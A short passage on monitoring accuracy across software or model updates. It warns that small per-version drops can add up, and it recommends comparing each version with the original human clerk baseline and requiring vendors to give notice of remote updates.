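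Small losses can still add up. If five updates each lower accuracy by 0.3 points, each could pass a test that allows a one-point drop from the previous version, but the pipeline would end up 1.5 points less accurate than the version that matched the clerks. The company should therefore also compare each new version with the original human baseline. It may not know when a change happens if the seller or the model's developer can update the software remotely. A contract can require advance notice and continued access to the old version until the new one has passed.
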